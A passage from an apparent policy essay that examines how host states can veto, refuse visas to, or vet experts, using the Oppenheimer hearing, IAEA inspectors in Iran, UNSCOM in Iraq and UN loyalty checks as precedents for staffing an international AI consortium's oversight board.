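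This committee was perhaps the closest thing to an expert board in the early nuclear age, although it could only advise. In October 1949, all eight members present opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb. President Truman overruled them three months later.

By 1953 Oppenheimer had left the committee but was still an AEC consultant, under a contract that ran until 30 June 1954. That November William Borden, a former senior congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off his access to secrets. In December the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Oppenheimer that the agency was suspending his clearance. Oppenheimer could have resigned quietly, but he asked for a hearing.

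Most of the charges against J. Robert Oppenheimer concerned his communist friends, relatives and donations in the 1930s and early 1940s. The AEC already knew about much of this in 1947, when it reviewed his file and kept him on. But the letter of charges also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman had decided to go ahead with it. The government was therefore using the advice he had given as evidence that he couldn't be trusted with secrets.

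The hearing began in April 1954 before a three-member board. Oppenheimer's lead lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets, while the AEC's lawyer could stay. The FBI also eavesdropped on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss.

Isidor Rabi, the physicist who succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman, told the board that he saw no need for any of it. Oppenheimer was only a consultant, he said, and "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period".

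The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June, the day before his contract was due to expire, the AEC's commissioners also voted against him, four to one. In both votes, the only scientist on the panel dissented.

The government may have been punishing Oppenheimer for his advice on the hydrogen bomb, as many scientists concluded, but the record doesn't prove it. The majority of the commissioners said they were relying on his associations and defects of character, not on his opinions about the bomb. These grounds were not entirely a pretext, since Oppenheimer admitted he had lied to security officers in 1943 about being approached, through a friend, to pass information to the Soviet Union.

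But Henry Smyth, the dissenting commissioner, found no sign in the record that Oppenheimer had ever given away a secret. The timing is also hard to explain as a security measure, because the AEC could have protected its secrets just by letting his contract run out. The hearing added an official finding that he could not be trusted, which made it hard for any other part of the government to use him.

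In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the 1954 decision on his clearance on the ground that the AEC had used a flawed process and broken its own rules. She did not hold a new hearing on whether he should have had a clearance.

The formal process at least produced a transcript of nearly a thousand pages, which let historians and eventually Granholm see what had gone wrong. If the AEC had just stopped consulting Oppenheimer, as Rabi suggested, he would still have lost his influence over nuclear policy, but there would have been no formal decision to annul.

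### When the government approves company directors

American rules give the government a formal say over some board seats at companies that do classified work. Under Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a company needs a facility clearance before it can handle classified material. To get one, it must have certain people cleared to the same level, including the chair of the board, the most senior manager, and the officials in charge of security and of preventing insider threats.

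Other directors don't need a clearance if the board formally excludes them from classified information and from decisions that could affect the company's classified work. The company can therefore usually keep an ordinary director whom the government refuses to clear, but if the government refuses to clear the chair, the company has to find another chair or risk losing its facility clearance.

The government's say is much greater where a foreign owner could influence the company. The rules let officials choose among several arrangements, depending on how much power the owner has:

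| Foreign owner's position | Usual arrangement | Directors who need government approval |
|---|---|---|
| Has a stake, but no right to a board seat | Board resolution keeping the owner away from secrets | None under this arrangement |
| Has a right to a board seat, but not control | Security control agreement | At least one outside director |
| Has control and keeps a voice on the board | Special security agreement | Outside directors, who must outnumber the owner's representatives |
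| Has control but gives up nearly all of its say | Proxy agreement or voting trust | The proxy holders or trustees who take over the owner's votes |

An outside director in this system is someone with no previous ties to the company or its owner. A proxy holder also exercises the foreign owner's voting rights, and the owner keeps a say only in a few major matters, such as selling or dissolving the business. Both must be US citizens who live in the United States and have their own security clearances. The owner can propose candidates, but they can't serve until the government approves them.

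These appointment rules include an access veto. This has some advantages over how Zaid and Oppenheimer were treated, since the main requirements are public and an owner knows before nominating anyone that the government must agree. It also works tolerably well for companies, because many retired executives and officials could fill such a seat, whereas Ana would be hard to replace.

The rules also use "independent" in a narrower sense than an expert board would. An outside director is independent of the foreign owner, but she owes her seat partly to the American government and must help protect its secrets. This arrangement suits a defence contractor, but it would be a serious flaw on a board that might have to tell the American government that a training run it favours is too dangerous.

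The same rules could apply directly to a consortium if it ran its American data centre through a local company and the work was classified. The other member states would count as foreign interests, and if they jointly controlled the company, officials could insist on American outside directors or proxy holders. Ana could not serve as either, whatever her qualifications. The members could avoid this by negotiating an exemption or giving the data centre a different legal form, but they would have to do so before the company applied for its facility clearance. After that, the American government could refuse to let the work begin until it had approved the directors.

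## Inspectors whom states may refuse

American officials vet a company's directors to keep foreigners away from secrets, but a state that accepts nuclear inspections has already agreed to let foreigners into its nuclear plants and only has to settle which ones. The IAEA has let states refuse individual inspectors for more than 50 years, so its history is probably the best evidence of how governments use a veto over individual experts.

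### How a state accepts or refuses an inspector

Most countries without nuclear weapons have a safeguards agreement based on a single model text, which diplomats call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 9 the IAEA needs the state's consent to each inspector, and paragraph 85 lays down most of the procedure:

1. The Director General, who heads the agency, writes to the state with the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of an official he wants to send.
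2. The state has 30 days to tell him whether it accepts.
3. If it does, he may designate the official as an inspector for that state.
4. The state can object when it receives the proposal or at any time after the designation. The agency must then propose somebody else.
5. If the state keeps refusing people and this would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, "with a view to appropriate action".

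Iran's agreement came into force in May 1974. Its Article 9, printed in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (1974), is almost the same as paragraph 9 of the model.

The state doesn't have to give a reason or show that the official did anything wrong. It can refuse as many people as it likes, and it can refuse everyone from a particular country, because the Director General's letter must give each official's nationality. The agency must offer a replacement, but the state can refuse that person too, and the replacement doesn't have to know as much as the inspector the state refused.

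Neither paragraph covers a state that never replies. The Director General may designate officials whom the state has accepted, so silence seems to count as a refusal, whereas some later treaties treat it as approval. The model makes one exception, for the first checks after an agreement comes into force. If approving inspectors for these checks within 30 days looks impossible, the agency designates some temporarily. A consortium could make this the general rule, so that an expert like Ana would start work while State B was still deciding.

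Even after designation, the state usually learns who is coming before each visit. For routine inspections the agency gives at least 24 hours' or a week's notice, depending on the type of plant, and has to name the inspectors. It can carry out some routine inspections unannounced. The state must also issue visas to designated inspectors "as quickly as possible", though without any fixed deadline. (Visas can be a problem for the inspected side too, as Iran's nuclear chief learned when he failed to get one.)

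The main check on abuse is referral to the Board of Governors, but the conditions are vague. Refusals must be repeated and must hinder inspections. A state that removes eight inspectors in a single letter has arguably refused only once, and removing one good inspector a year may never do enough damage at any one time. The Board's strongest power, under paragraph 19, is to report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency can't verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The Board seems very unlikely to go that far over one or two inspectors.

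Either side can also take a dispute about the agreement to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. This would probably not help an inspector, because a state that objects to her is using a right the agreement gives it, and the arbitrators would have no standard for judging whether it had used that right badly. The American judges in *Lee* gave much the same reason for staying out of clearance decisions.

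### How Iran has used the right

Iran has removed or refused inspectors at least six times since 2006. The first well-known case involved Chris Charlier, a Belgian who led the agency's inspection team in Iran. According to press reports at the time, he had complained publicly about how closely Iranian officials restricted his team. In 2006 Iran asked the agency to take him off inspections there, and the agency did, though he reportedly kept working on Iran from Vienna.

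The next refusal was much larger. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council first imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme, Iran turned away 38 inspectors. The agency replied that it still had enough designated inspectors to do its job.

On 10 June 2010, the day after the Security Council tightened sanctions on Iran, the IAEA received a letter in which Iran objected to two more inspectors. Ali Akbar Salehi, Iran's nuclear chief at the time, accused them of false reporting. The IAEA (2010) answered that its latest report on Iran was "fully accurate" and that it had full confidence in both inspectors' professionalism and impartiality. This defence didn't help the inspectors, because Iran could refuse them whether or not the report they had worked on was accurate.

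The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the major powers addressed part of the problem. Iran promised to raise the number of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150, and generally to accept people from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which did not include the United States. The deal did not specify what expertise inspectors should have, and Iran stopped implementing it altogether in February 2021.

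Expertise mattered in January 2023, when a Russian inspector who specialized in enrichment noticed a subtle change to a cascade, a group of linked centrifuges that enrich uranium. Iran had not told the agency about the change, which had raised enrichment to 83.7%, a record for Iran and close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. Iran withdrew its consent to that inspector later in the year, according to diplomats quoted in VOA's *Iran's Barring of Inspectors Is Serious Blow to IAEA's Work, Grossi Says* (2023).

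On 16 September 2023 Iran de-designated several more inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, wrote in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it, people with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology".

The agency has never said how many people this was. One diplomat told Reuters, whose story VOA carried, that there were eight, all French or German, and that only one enrichment expert remained on the Iran team. A second diplomat thought the agency probably had fewer than five other people with the necessary skills. That diplomat said that few countries have this expertise and that those that do are usually reluctant to part with it.

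A diplomat quoted by Dawn (2023) said that Iran had removed every French and German member of the team, which already had no Americans or Britons. TASS's *Iran revokes accreditation from IAEA's German, French inspectors* also reported that the inspectors were French and German, citing Iran's Tasnim news agency.

Iran gave two explanations that don't fit together very well. Its foreign ministry first called the removals a response to "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to AFP's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Earlier that week the four governments had warned that the Board might have to take further action if Iran didn't cooperate. On this account the inspectors had done nothing wrong. But in October Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused the inspectors of having "politically oriented agendas"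 (Davenport, *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*, 2023), and Article 9 did not require him to offer evidence.

Iran may have deliberately removed the inspectors most likely to catch it. If the eight people made up a third of the core group, the group had about 24 members, out of more than 100 inspectors designated for Iran. If Iran had picked eight names at random from the whole list, the chance that all eight belonged to the core group would have been around two in a million.

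The removals were not random, but this doesn't establish the motive. If France and Germany supplied much of the expertise, a government that only wanted to punish those countries would have removed the same people. The removal of the Russian inspector is better evidence of targeting, because Russia was not one of the four governments Iran was angry with and the inspector had recently caught an undeclared change. However, that account comes only from unnamed diplomats.

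### How the Board responded

Grossi acknowledged from the start that the agreement "formally permitted" what Iran did in September 2023, but he condemned it as "disproportionate and unprecedented". Iran had refused far more people in 2007, so the 2023 action was presumably unprecedented because of how much expertise it removed.

Three days after the removals, the four Western governments demanded that Iran reverse them immediately, but promised only to respond in light of further reports from Grossi (German Federal Foreign Office, *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors*, 2023). Davenport reports that in November Grossi called the loss a "very serious blow" and the Board ended its quarterly meeting without acting. On 5 June 2024, almost nine months after the removals, the Board passed a resolution calling on Iran to "reverse its withdrawal" of the inspectors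 (IAEA, 2024).

On 14 November 2024, Iran agreed to consider accepting four other experienced inspectors, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024). Grossi welcomed this, but it isn't clear whether Iran accepted any of the four.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that 116 inspectors were designated for Iran at the time of the offer and 122 by early September 2025. These totals don't show how many of the inspectors would notice an altered cascade.

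Nobody outside the agency, and perhaps nobody inside it, can say how much harm the removals did. Inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants until days before Israel attacked them in June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% by then, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. The remaining staff could evidently still measure what Iran showed them. The missing specialists would have been most useful for noticing things Iran had not declared, and the agency may never find out if it overlooked something of that kind.

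### The papers from Fordow

Iran had a better case for its next removal of inspectors. On 14 May 2025, after inspecting the underground enrichment plant at Fordow, two inspectors kept some pages describing its interior and took them to Vienna instead of returning them to the agency's workplace at the site. The agency gave the pages back on 26 May and told Iran it regretted the oversight. On 14 August Iran accused the inspectors of breaching the safeguards agreement and objected to their continued designation.

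The agency admits the mistake but considers the removal unjustified. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security, and there was no breach of confidentiality.

The agreement has no impartial reviewer, so Iran's view prevailed in this case. The two sides agreed on most of the facts, and a reviewer could have decided whether the mistake called for removal or a reprimand. The reviewer might also have asked why Iran did not object until August, after the Board had found Iran in breach of its obligations and the United States had bombed Fordow.

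A consortium should expect cases like this, because people who work with secret documents sometimes carry them out of the building by accident. If Ana did so, State B would have a legitimate reason to worry about her, but it could also use the incident to remove an expert it already disliked.

### When no inspector gets in

Since June 2025 the main dispute has been about whether anyone may inspect at all. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to pull out all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

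Some inspections later resumed. The agency visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August 2025. In September it agreed new procedures with Iran in Cairo, and Iran then opened almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution about Iran's programme, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

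Iran has not let any inspector into the sites bombed in June 2025. In August 2026 Eslami said that access would require an agreed protocol for inspecting sites under wartime conditions, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In November Iran said that monitoring talks could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further attacks, as AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports.

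The Western governments call this stonewalling. Their statement, quoted in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), cites Grossi as saying that no technical reason now prevents the agency from reaching the sites. In the previous quarter, the only inspections in Iran had been at Bushehr.

This differs from refusing named inspectors. In early September 2025 the agency still had 122 inspectors designated for Iran, but only those who went to Bushehr could inspect anything. Iran may legally object to an individual inspector at any time, but the agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

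The Board has accordingly taken stronger action over access than it ever did over the removals. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its obligations. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action by the Council, so the referral is unlikely to lead to anything, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

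State B could do the same to a consortium by closing its data centre to every expert. Rules about Ana's designation wouldn't help her then, but everyone would know that B had closed the site. The members could agree in advance that no training run may continue at a site their experts can't enter, which would give B a reason to keep it open. The agency has no comparable leverage over Iran. The members' rule would not apply if B removed only Ana, because inspections would continue and the site would appear open.

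### The Americans in Iraq

In 1997, Iraq had no agreed right to refuse any inspector. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created a Special Commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had to accept the commission as a condition of the ceasefire. Many of the inspectors were experts on loan from governments, including that of the United States.

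On 29 October 1997 Iraq gave the American inspectors a week to leave. The commission kept sending out teams that included Americans, and Iraq kept stopping the Americans. The commission called off those inspections because it did not accept that Iraq could choose the inspectors. On 12 November the Security Council condemned Iraq and approved a travel ban on officials who obstructed inspections. Iraq expelled the Americans the next day. The commission's chairman, Richard Butler, then withdrew everyone else except a small staff in Baghdad.

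About a week later, after Russian mediation, Iraq let the inspectors return, including the Americans. The commission had its inspectors back within weeks. The IAEA continued with its remaining inspectors, but more than a year after losing the French and German ones, it still did not have them back.

The withdrawal may not have been the only cause of this. Iraq had been defeated and was under heavy sanctions, the United States was threatening force, and the Security Council was more united than it is now over Iran. Iraq also had no right it could invoke.

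Because the commission refused to work without the Americans, it could do little for about three weeks, and Butler reported that Iraq had moved equipment out of view of the monitoring cameras. A consortium that suspended all oversight whenever a host excluded one expert would run the same risk, unless the training run also stopped.

Iraq had long complained that inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) were spying for the United States. It had an obvious motive for saying so, having hidden a biological weapons programme from them for years, but there was some truth in the complaint. Early in 1999, after UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq for good, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission as cover. According to the Washington Post, American agents had hidden listening equipment in the commission's remote monitoring system and used it to intercept Iraqi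 military communications without the commission's knowledge.

The commission itself had also eavesdropped, with help from friendly intelligence services, to learn how Iraq concealed its weapons. Rolf Ekéus, who led it until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had pressed it to collect information outside its mandate, including on Saddam Hussein's movements.

This is the best evidence for distrusting inspectors because of their nationality. It doesn't show that the Americans Iraq expelled were spies, and expelling them would not have removed a listening device from a relay tower. A state worried about that kind of spying would do better to examine the equipment inspectors bring in, which also harms the inspection less than turning away a skilled inspector.

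The Security Council later replaced the commission with a new body whose inspectors were United Nations employees, no longer on loan from governments. A consortium could also employ its experts directly, which would remove one honest reason for refusing them. Some suspicion would remain, because a government can still pressure its own nationals, whoever employs them.

Iran has similar worries today. AP reports that Iran complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency's work must stay confidential. An inspector who has just visited an enrichment plant is an obvious target for such an offer, as would be an expert who had just examined the weights of the world's most capable AI model.

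### From inspectors to board members

An expert board would probably have some of the same problems. A host that can object at any time will be tempted to do so when it is angry with an expert's home state. The board could then lose experts with rare skills, as the agency lost its enrichment experts. Other members may protest, but they will find it hard to do much more if the treaty allows the refusal.

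The comparison is weaker here because inspectors are easier to replace than board members. When Iran refuses an inspector, a colleague can go to the same plant, follow the same procedures and send the measurements to the same office in Vienna. The colleague may be less skilled, which is what made the 2023 removals so serious, but the agency still makes the judgement. Losing eight of more than 100 inspectors reduced the team by about 7%, though it took a third of the most experienced. A board of five loses 20% of its votes when it loses one member, which can be enough to change the decision, as in the earlier example of the blocked training run.

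A refusal also restricts an inspector less than it could restrict Ana. An inspector whom Iran refuses can still work in other countries, such as Japan or Brazil, or study Iranian data at headquarters, as Charlier reportedly did. If the consortium has only one data centre, State B's refusal would keep Ana away from everything the board is supposed to oversee.

The IAEA avoids part of this problem by separating the people who inspect from the people who vote. Iran could remove the French and German inspectors, but the French and German governments could still vote against it on the Board of Governors. A consortium could do the same. Inspectors, whom a state might refuse within limits, would visit the data centres and run the tests. The expert members would vote on what the inspectors found, and an expert who was refused access would keep her seat and her vote.

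This arrangement would protect Ana's vote better than her judgement, because she would have to rely on what a less specialised inspector thought worth recording. It would work much better if she could tell the inspectors which tests to run and see the full results, but the host might refuse her the results as well.

The duty to propose an alternative would transfer worst to expert boards. For inspectors it is a sensible compromise, because the state can avoid someone it distrusts and the inspection still takes place. If a consortium applied it to board members without limiting refusals, State B could keep refusing nominees until the consortium offered someone whose opinions it liked. State B would then have chosen the board member, although the treaty gave it no power to appoint one.

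## Visas, travel bans and vetting by an expert's own government

A state that has accepted an inspector can still keep him out by withholding a visa. Similarly, State B's border officials may stop Ana even after the rest of B's government has agreed to her appointment. Her own government, State A, can also stop her by questioning her loyalty, recalling her if it lent her to the post, or taking away her passport. The consortium may find State A's actions harder to fight because they concern a state and its own citizen.

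### What hosts have promised

The best-known promise to admit people is in the Headquarters Agreement that the United Nations (1947) signed with the United States. American authorities may not impose "any impediments" on people travelling to or from UN headquarters on official business. The agreement covers government representatives, UN officials and experts on missions for the UN, so it would probably protect Ana if the consortium were a UN body that met in New York. It applies regardless of relations between the United States and the traveller's government. The United States must issue visas free of charge and "as promptly as possible", and it can't make people leave because of what they do in their official capacity.

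The United States and the UN have never agreed on whether this promise has a security exception. When Congress approved the agreement in 1947, it added that nothing in the agreement weakened the country's right to safeguard its own security, and American governments have relied on this to refuse entry to individuals. The UN's lawyers reject that reading. In 1988 the UN Legal Counsel said that the people covered have an "unrestricted right" to enter the United States on their way to headquarters, and his successor has confirmed this, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (2024). If the host alone decides when security is at stake, the agreement mostly protects people the host would have admitted anyway.

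US State Department papers from the early 1950s describe a partial compromise for people who were not representing governments, which would include experts. If the United States gave someone a visa and then refused her entry at the border, American diplomats could choose to give the Secretary-General an outline of the reasons without revealing their sources. The Secretary-General could not overrule the refusal, but someone outside the host government would at least know what the accusation was.

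Inspection treaties set firmer deadlines. The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol, which many states have added to their safeguards agreements, requires states to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021). States have one month to issue them. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* allows only 48 hours, but the treaty has never come into force.

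In both treaties the duty begins only once the state has accepted the inspector. It prevents a visa office from undoing that acceptance, but it doesn't limit the state's right to refuse someone initially. A consortium could require its members to issue visas for an expert's full term on the day she is appointed. B could still cancel Ana's visa later, but it would have to take a visible decision and couldn't keep her out by leaving her application unprocessed.

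### Enforcing a visa duty

Under section 21 of the Headquarters Agreement, any dispute that negotiation can't settle goes to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. The UN has hardly been able to use this remedy.

The United States came closest to arbitration under the UN Headquarters Agreement in 1988, after Congress passed a law to close the New York office of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which had observer status at the UN. The International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the United States had to go to arbitration, but the government never did. The office stayed open because an American judge ruled that Congress had not clearly overridden the agreement, and the government decided not to appeal.

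Later that year the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the PLO's leader, who wanted to address the General Assembly. The Assembly temporarily moved to Geneva to hear him (Deen, 2026, *US Visas for Ruthless Autocrats to Address UN*). It could do so because it needs little more than a large hall and interpreters. A consortium could also move its board meetings, but it could hardly move a data centre.

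Since then, UN members have mostly complained. In a 2022 debate on the host country's conduct, Venezuela said on behalf of a group of states that arbitration seemed to be the only viable way forward, according to the UN summary of the meeting. Two years later, the General Assembly's legal committee approved a text asking the Secretary-General "once again" to give arbitration the most serious consideration. He appears never to have started a case over a visa. The UN may be reluctant to bring one against the United States, which hosts its headquarters, pays more of its budget than most members do, and might ignore the ruling.

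It isn't clear whether refusals are becoming more common. In its 2024 text, the legal committee expressed "serious concern" about several cases but also noted that the share of visas not issued had fallen somewhat. In May 2026 the United States kept Iran's foreign minister and a Russian deputy foreign minister from a Security Council debate, according to PassBlue's *US Blocks Iranian and Russian VIPs From Participating in Security Council Debate* (2026). Asked about the trend, a UN spokesman said he seemed to get such questions "slightly more frequently" than he used to, but that his impression might be wrong. The overall rate matters less for an expert board, because a host that admits nearly everyone can still refuse a particular expert.

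In September 2026 the United States refused visas to the Palestinian leadership for a second year. It said that the Palestinian Authority had kept pursuing Israel in international courts and paying the families of prisoners convicted of attacks on Israelis (Lee, *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation*, 2026). These reasons concern the Authority's conduct and would apply equally to any official it sent. The UN Secretary-General expressed regret (Xinhua, *UN chief regrets U.S. denial of visas to Palestinian officials*, 2026), and the European Union asked Washington to reconsider (EEAS, *UNGA81/Palestine*). The UN General Assembly again let President Abbas take part by video.

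An earlier dispute that year is more worrying for an expert board, because it concerned who could hold office. Riyad Mansour, the Palestinian ambassador to the UN, was running for one of the General Assembly's 21 vice-presidencies. On 19 May the State Department told its diplomats in Jerusalem to press Palestinian officials to withdraw him, and to warn them that the whole delegation might otherwise lose its visas. NPR (2026) obtained the cable, which said that Mansour had a history of accusing Israel of genocide and that his bid "fuels tension". He had already given up a bid for the Assembly's presidency in February after American lobbying, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressures Palestinian UN envoy to drop General Assembly vice presidency*.

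Kotan (2026), in *Palestinian UN ambassador withdraws vice presidency bid after US pressure*, reports that the Palestinian ambassador withdrew from this race as well within days. The United States has one vote among the Assembly's 193 members and might well have lost the election. It used a threat over visas to get the result it wanted before anyone voted. It didn't have to revoke any visas, so this case would not appear in a list of visa refusals.

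### Eslami and the Vienna conference

Sometimes a host keeps a person out because another state insists on it. In September 2026 Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, was due to address the IAEA's annual conference in Vienna. Austria, as the agency's host, would normally have had to admit him. But a year earlier France, Britain and Germany had brought back UN sanctions on Iran, including a travel ban on Eslami and certain other officials.

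Austria asked the Security Council's sanctions committee to exempt Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, from sanctions so that he could attend an IAEA meeting. The United States objected, the committee refused, and Austria kept him out (ABC News, *Iran denounces Austria for blocking its nuclear chief from a meeting*, 2026). Iran says Austria had already given Eslami a visa and then revoked it (Murphy, *Iran protests as US prevents its nuclear chief attending IAEA meeting*, 2026).

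Iran and Russia accused Austria of breaking its duty as a host. Austria answered that the committee's decision obliged it to refuse him. Austria was probably right if the restored sanctions are valid, because a state's obligations under the UN Charter override its other treaties. But Iran, Russia and China say the sanctions have no legal force.

Sanctions committees decide by consensus, so any one of the Security Council's 15 members could have blocked the exemption. The American ambassador in Vienna said his government could not let Eslami travel "without any meaningful cooperation on nuclear safeguards". The United States was using his attendance as leverage in a wider dispute, even though the meeting was in a country whose border it does not control. Even with a perfect visa agreement with the consortium, State B could still have to turn Ana away because of a sanctions list. This is unlikely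 for most academics, but the Security Council has listed weapons scientists before, and some AI experts have worked on military systems.

Eslami was a state delegate, so his absence did limited damage to Iran. Iran lost its most senior speaker for the week, but it could still put its position to the conference through its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, who used his speech to protest. If Ana were missing from a meeting about deceptive models, no ambassador could give her assessment for her.

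### Regulators and scientists at the border

Hosts can also exclude people for work they did years earlier. On 23 December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, accusing them of pressing American technology companies to censor Americans. The best known was Thierry Breton, who had left office as a European commissioner more than a year earlier. He had championed the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The other four led organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

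None of the five was going to an international meeting, so the United States had no duty as host to admit them. A ban on campaigners is also weak evidence of how it would treat a member of a treaty body. But people who have regulated technology companies are natural candidates for an AI safety board, and those who think they may need an American visa now have a reason to be careful what they say about American companies.

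One of the five, Imran Ahmed, already lived in the United States as a permanent resident. He sued, and within days a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. People outside the country are much less likely to win in court. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors challenged a visa refusal that had stopped a Belgian Marxist from speaking at their universities. The Supreme Court held that judges would not second-guess such a refusal if the government gave, in good faith, a reason that was legitimate on its face. If Ana's colleagues on the board sued on her behalf, they could lose for the same reason.

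A host state can also delay experts' entry. On 5 January 2021 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, head of the World Health Organization (WHO), said he was "very disappointed" that China had not finalised the permissions for a team of scientists investigating the origins of COVID-19. Two of the scientists had already set off. Another WHO official said the problem was visas, while China's foreign ministry said the two sides were still settling dates and arrangements. The team reached Wuhan on 14 January.

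The nine-day delay probably did little harm to this investigation, since the first known cases were more than a year old by then. China may also have been telling the truth about the arrangements. On an expert board, a delay that long could make an expert miss a vote. The consortium could postpone the vote until every expert who applied in time had received a visa. But a host that wanted to stop the run could then do so by delaying an application, so the board would need the power to go ahead without the delayed expert after a fixed period, or to let her vote remotely.

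### American loyalty checks at the United Nations

The United States probably made the most elaborate attempt by any state to vet its own nationals at an international organisation. In 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury questioned American employees of the UN about communist ties. Several refused to answer, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, and Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed them.

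On 9 January 1953 President Truman made the vetting permanent with Executive Order 10422, which provided for background checks on Americans who worked for the UN or had applied to. From the middle of that year, the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board decided whether there was a "reasonable doubt" about each person's loyalty to the American government and sent its conclusion to the head of the organisation. The system later covered other UN agencies.

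The conclusion was officially only advice, but the United States paid about a third of the UN's budget, and a Secretary-General who ignored the advice could expect trouble from Congress. Economists and translators had to pass the same test of political loyalty. Its purpose was not to protect secrets, since most of the jobs it covered involved none.

Twenty-one of the dismissed employees took their cases to the UN Administrative Tribunal, an internal court for employment disputes. In August 1953 it found for 11 of them and ordered the UN to take four back. Its statute let the Secretary-General refuse if he thought reinstatement inadvisable, and Dag Hammarskjöld, who had replaced Lie, did so. The tribunal awarded the four money instead, and the awards to all 11 came to $179,420, an average of about $16,300 each.

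The United States did not want the UN to pay the employees. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse, and in July 1954 the Court advised, by nine votes to three, that it could not. The Court reasoned that the Assembly had created a genuine court whose judgments bound the UN, so the Assembly could not choose which judgments to honour. The employees received compensation, but the UN did not reinstate them.

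UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had an American director-general, Luther Evans. He declined to renew the contracts of four Americans who had refused to cooperate with the loyalty board. They took their cases to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which also hears UNESCO staff disputes, and won in 1955. The tribunal held that refusing to answer a government's questions did not prove a lack of integrity, and that the head of an international organisation must not help to carry out one member state's policy.

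UNESCO then asked the International Court of Justice whether the ILO tribunal had the authority to hear complaints about contracts that had run out. In October 1956 the Court advised that the tribunal did, but it did not rule on whether Evans had been right about the four employees. The advice means that a tribunal can examine why an organisation let someone's contract lapse, which still matters for an expert board because its members would probably serve fixed terms.

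The loyalty checks continued for three decades after these rulings. No international tribunal could strike down an American executive order, so the checks ended only after challenges in American courts. David Ozonoff, a professor of public health, wanted to work for the WHO and challenged the check he would have to undergo. In 1984 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, ruled that the loyalty test violated the First Amendment. By then the Supreme Court no longer let the government apply such broad tests to its own employees. A federal court in Pennsylvania reached a similar conclusion in 1986 in a case brought by William Hinton, an expert on Chinese farming, and the government gave up the checks.

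An American on an AGI consortium's board might not succeed in court as Ozonoff did. Ozonoff wanted to do public health work that required no secret information, so the judges could treat his case as an ordinary free speech case. If the government refused an AI expert a clearance for model weights, it would cite *Egan*, and judges would be much more reluctant to question the decision.

### Governments that lend their experts

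The Soviet Union chose which of its citizens worked at the UN, so it did not need a loyalty board. It sent them on **secondment**, an arrangement in which a government lends an employee to an organisation for a fixed period. Seconded officials promise to be independent, like other staff, but they depend on the government that lent them for their next job and often for their family's housing.

Vladimir Yakimetz was one such official who broke with his government. He joined the UN as a Russian translator in 1977 and later moved to an office that planned its programmes. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from Soviet government service. The UN barred him from the building. His superiors thought highly of his work and supported keeping him, and the Assembly had resolved that staff with five years of good service should receive "every reasonable consideration"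 for a permanent post. Even so, the UN let his contract expire that December.

Yakimetz lost before the UN tribunal in 1984, with one member dissenting. The majority accepted that a secondment involves the government, the employee and the organisation, and that nobody could extend it without the government's consent. It also accepted, on thin evidence, that the Secretary-General had given Yakimetz's case enough consideration. In 1987, by 11 votes to three, the International Court of Justice declined to find that the tribunal had misread the Charter.

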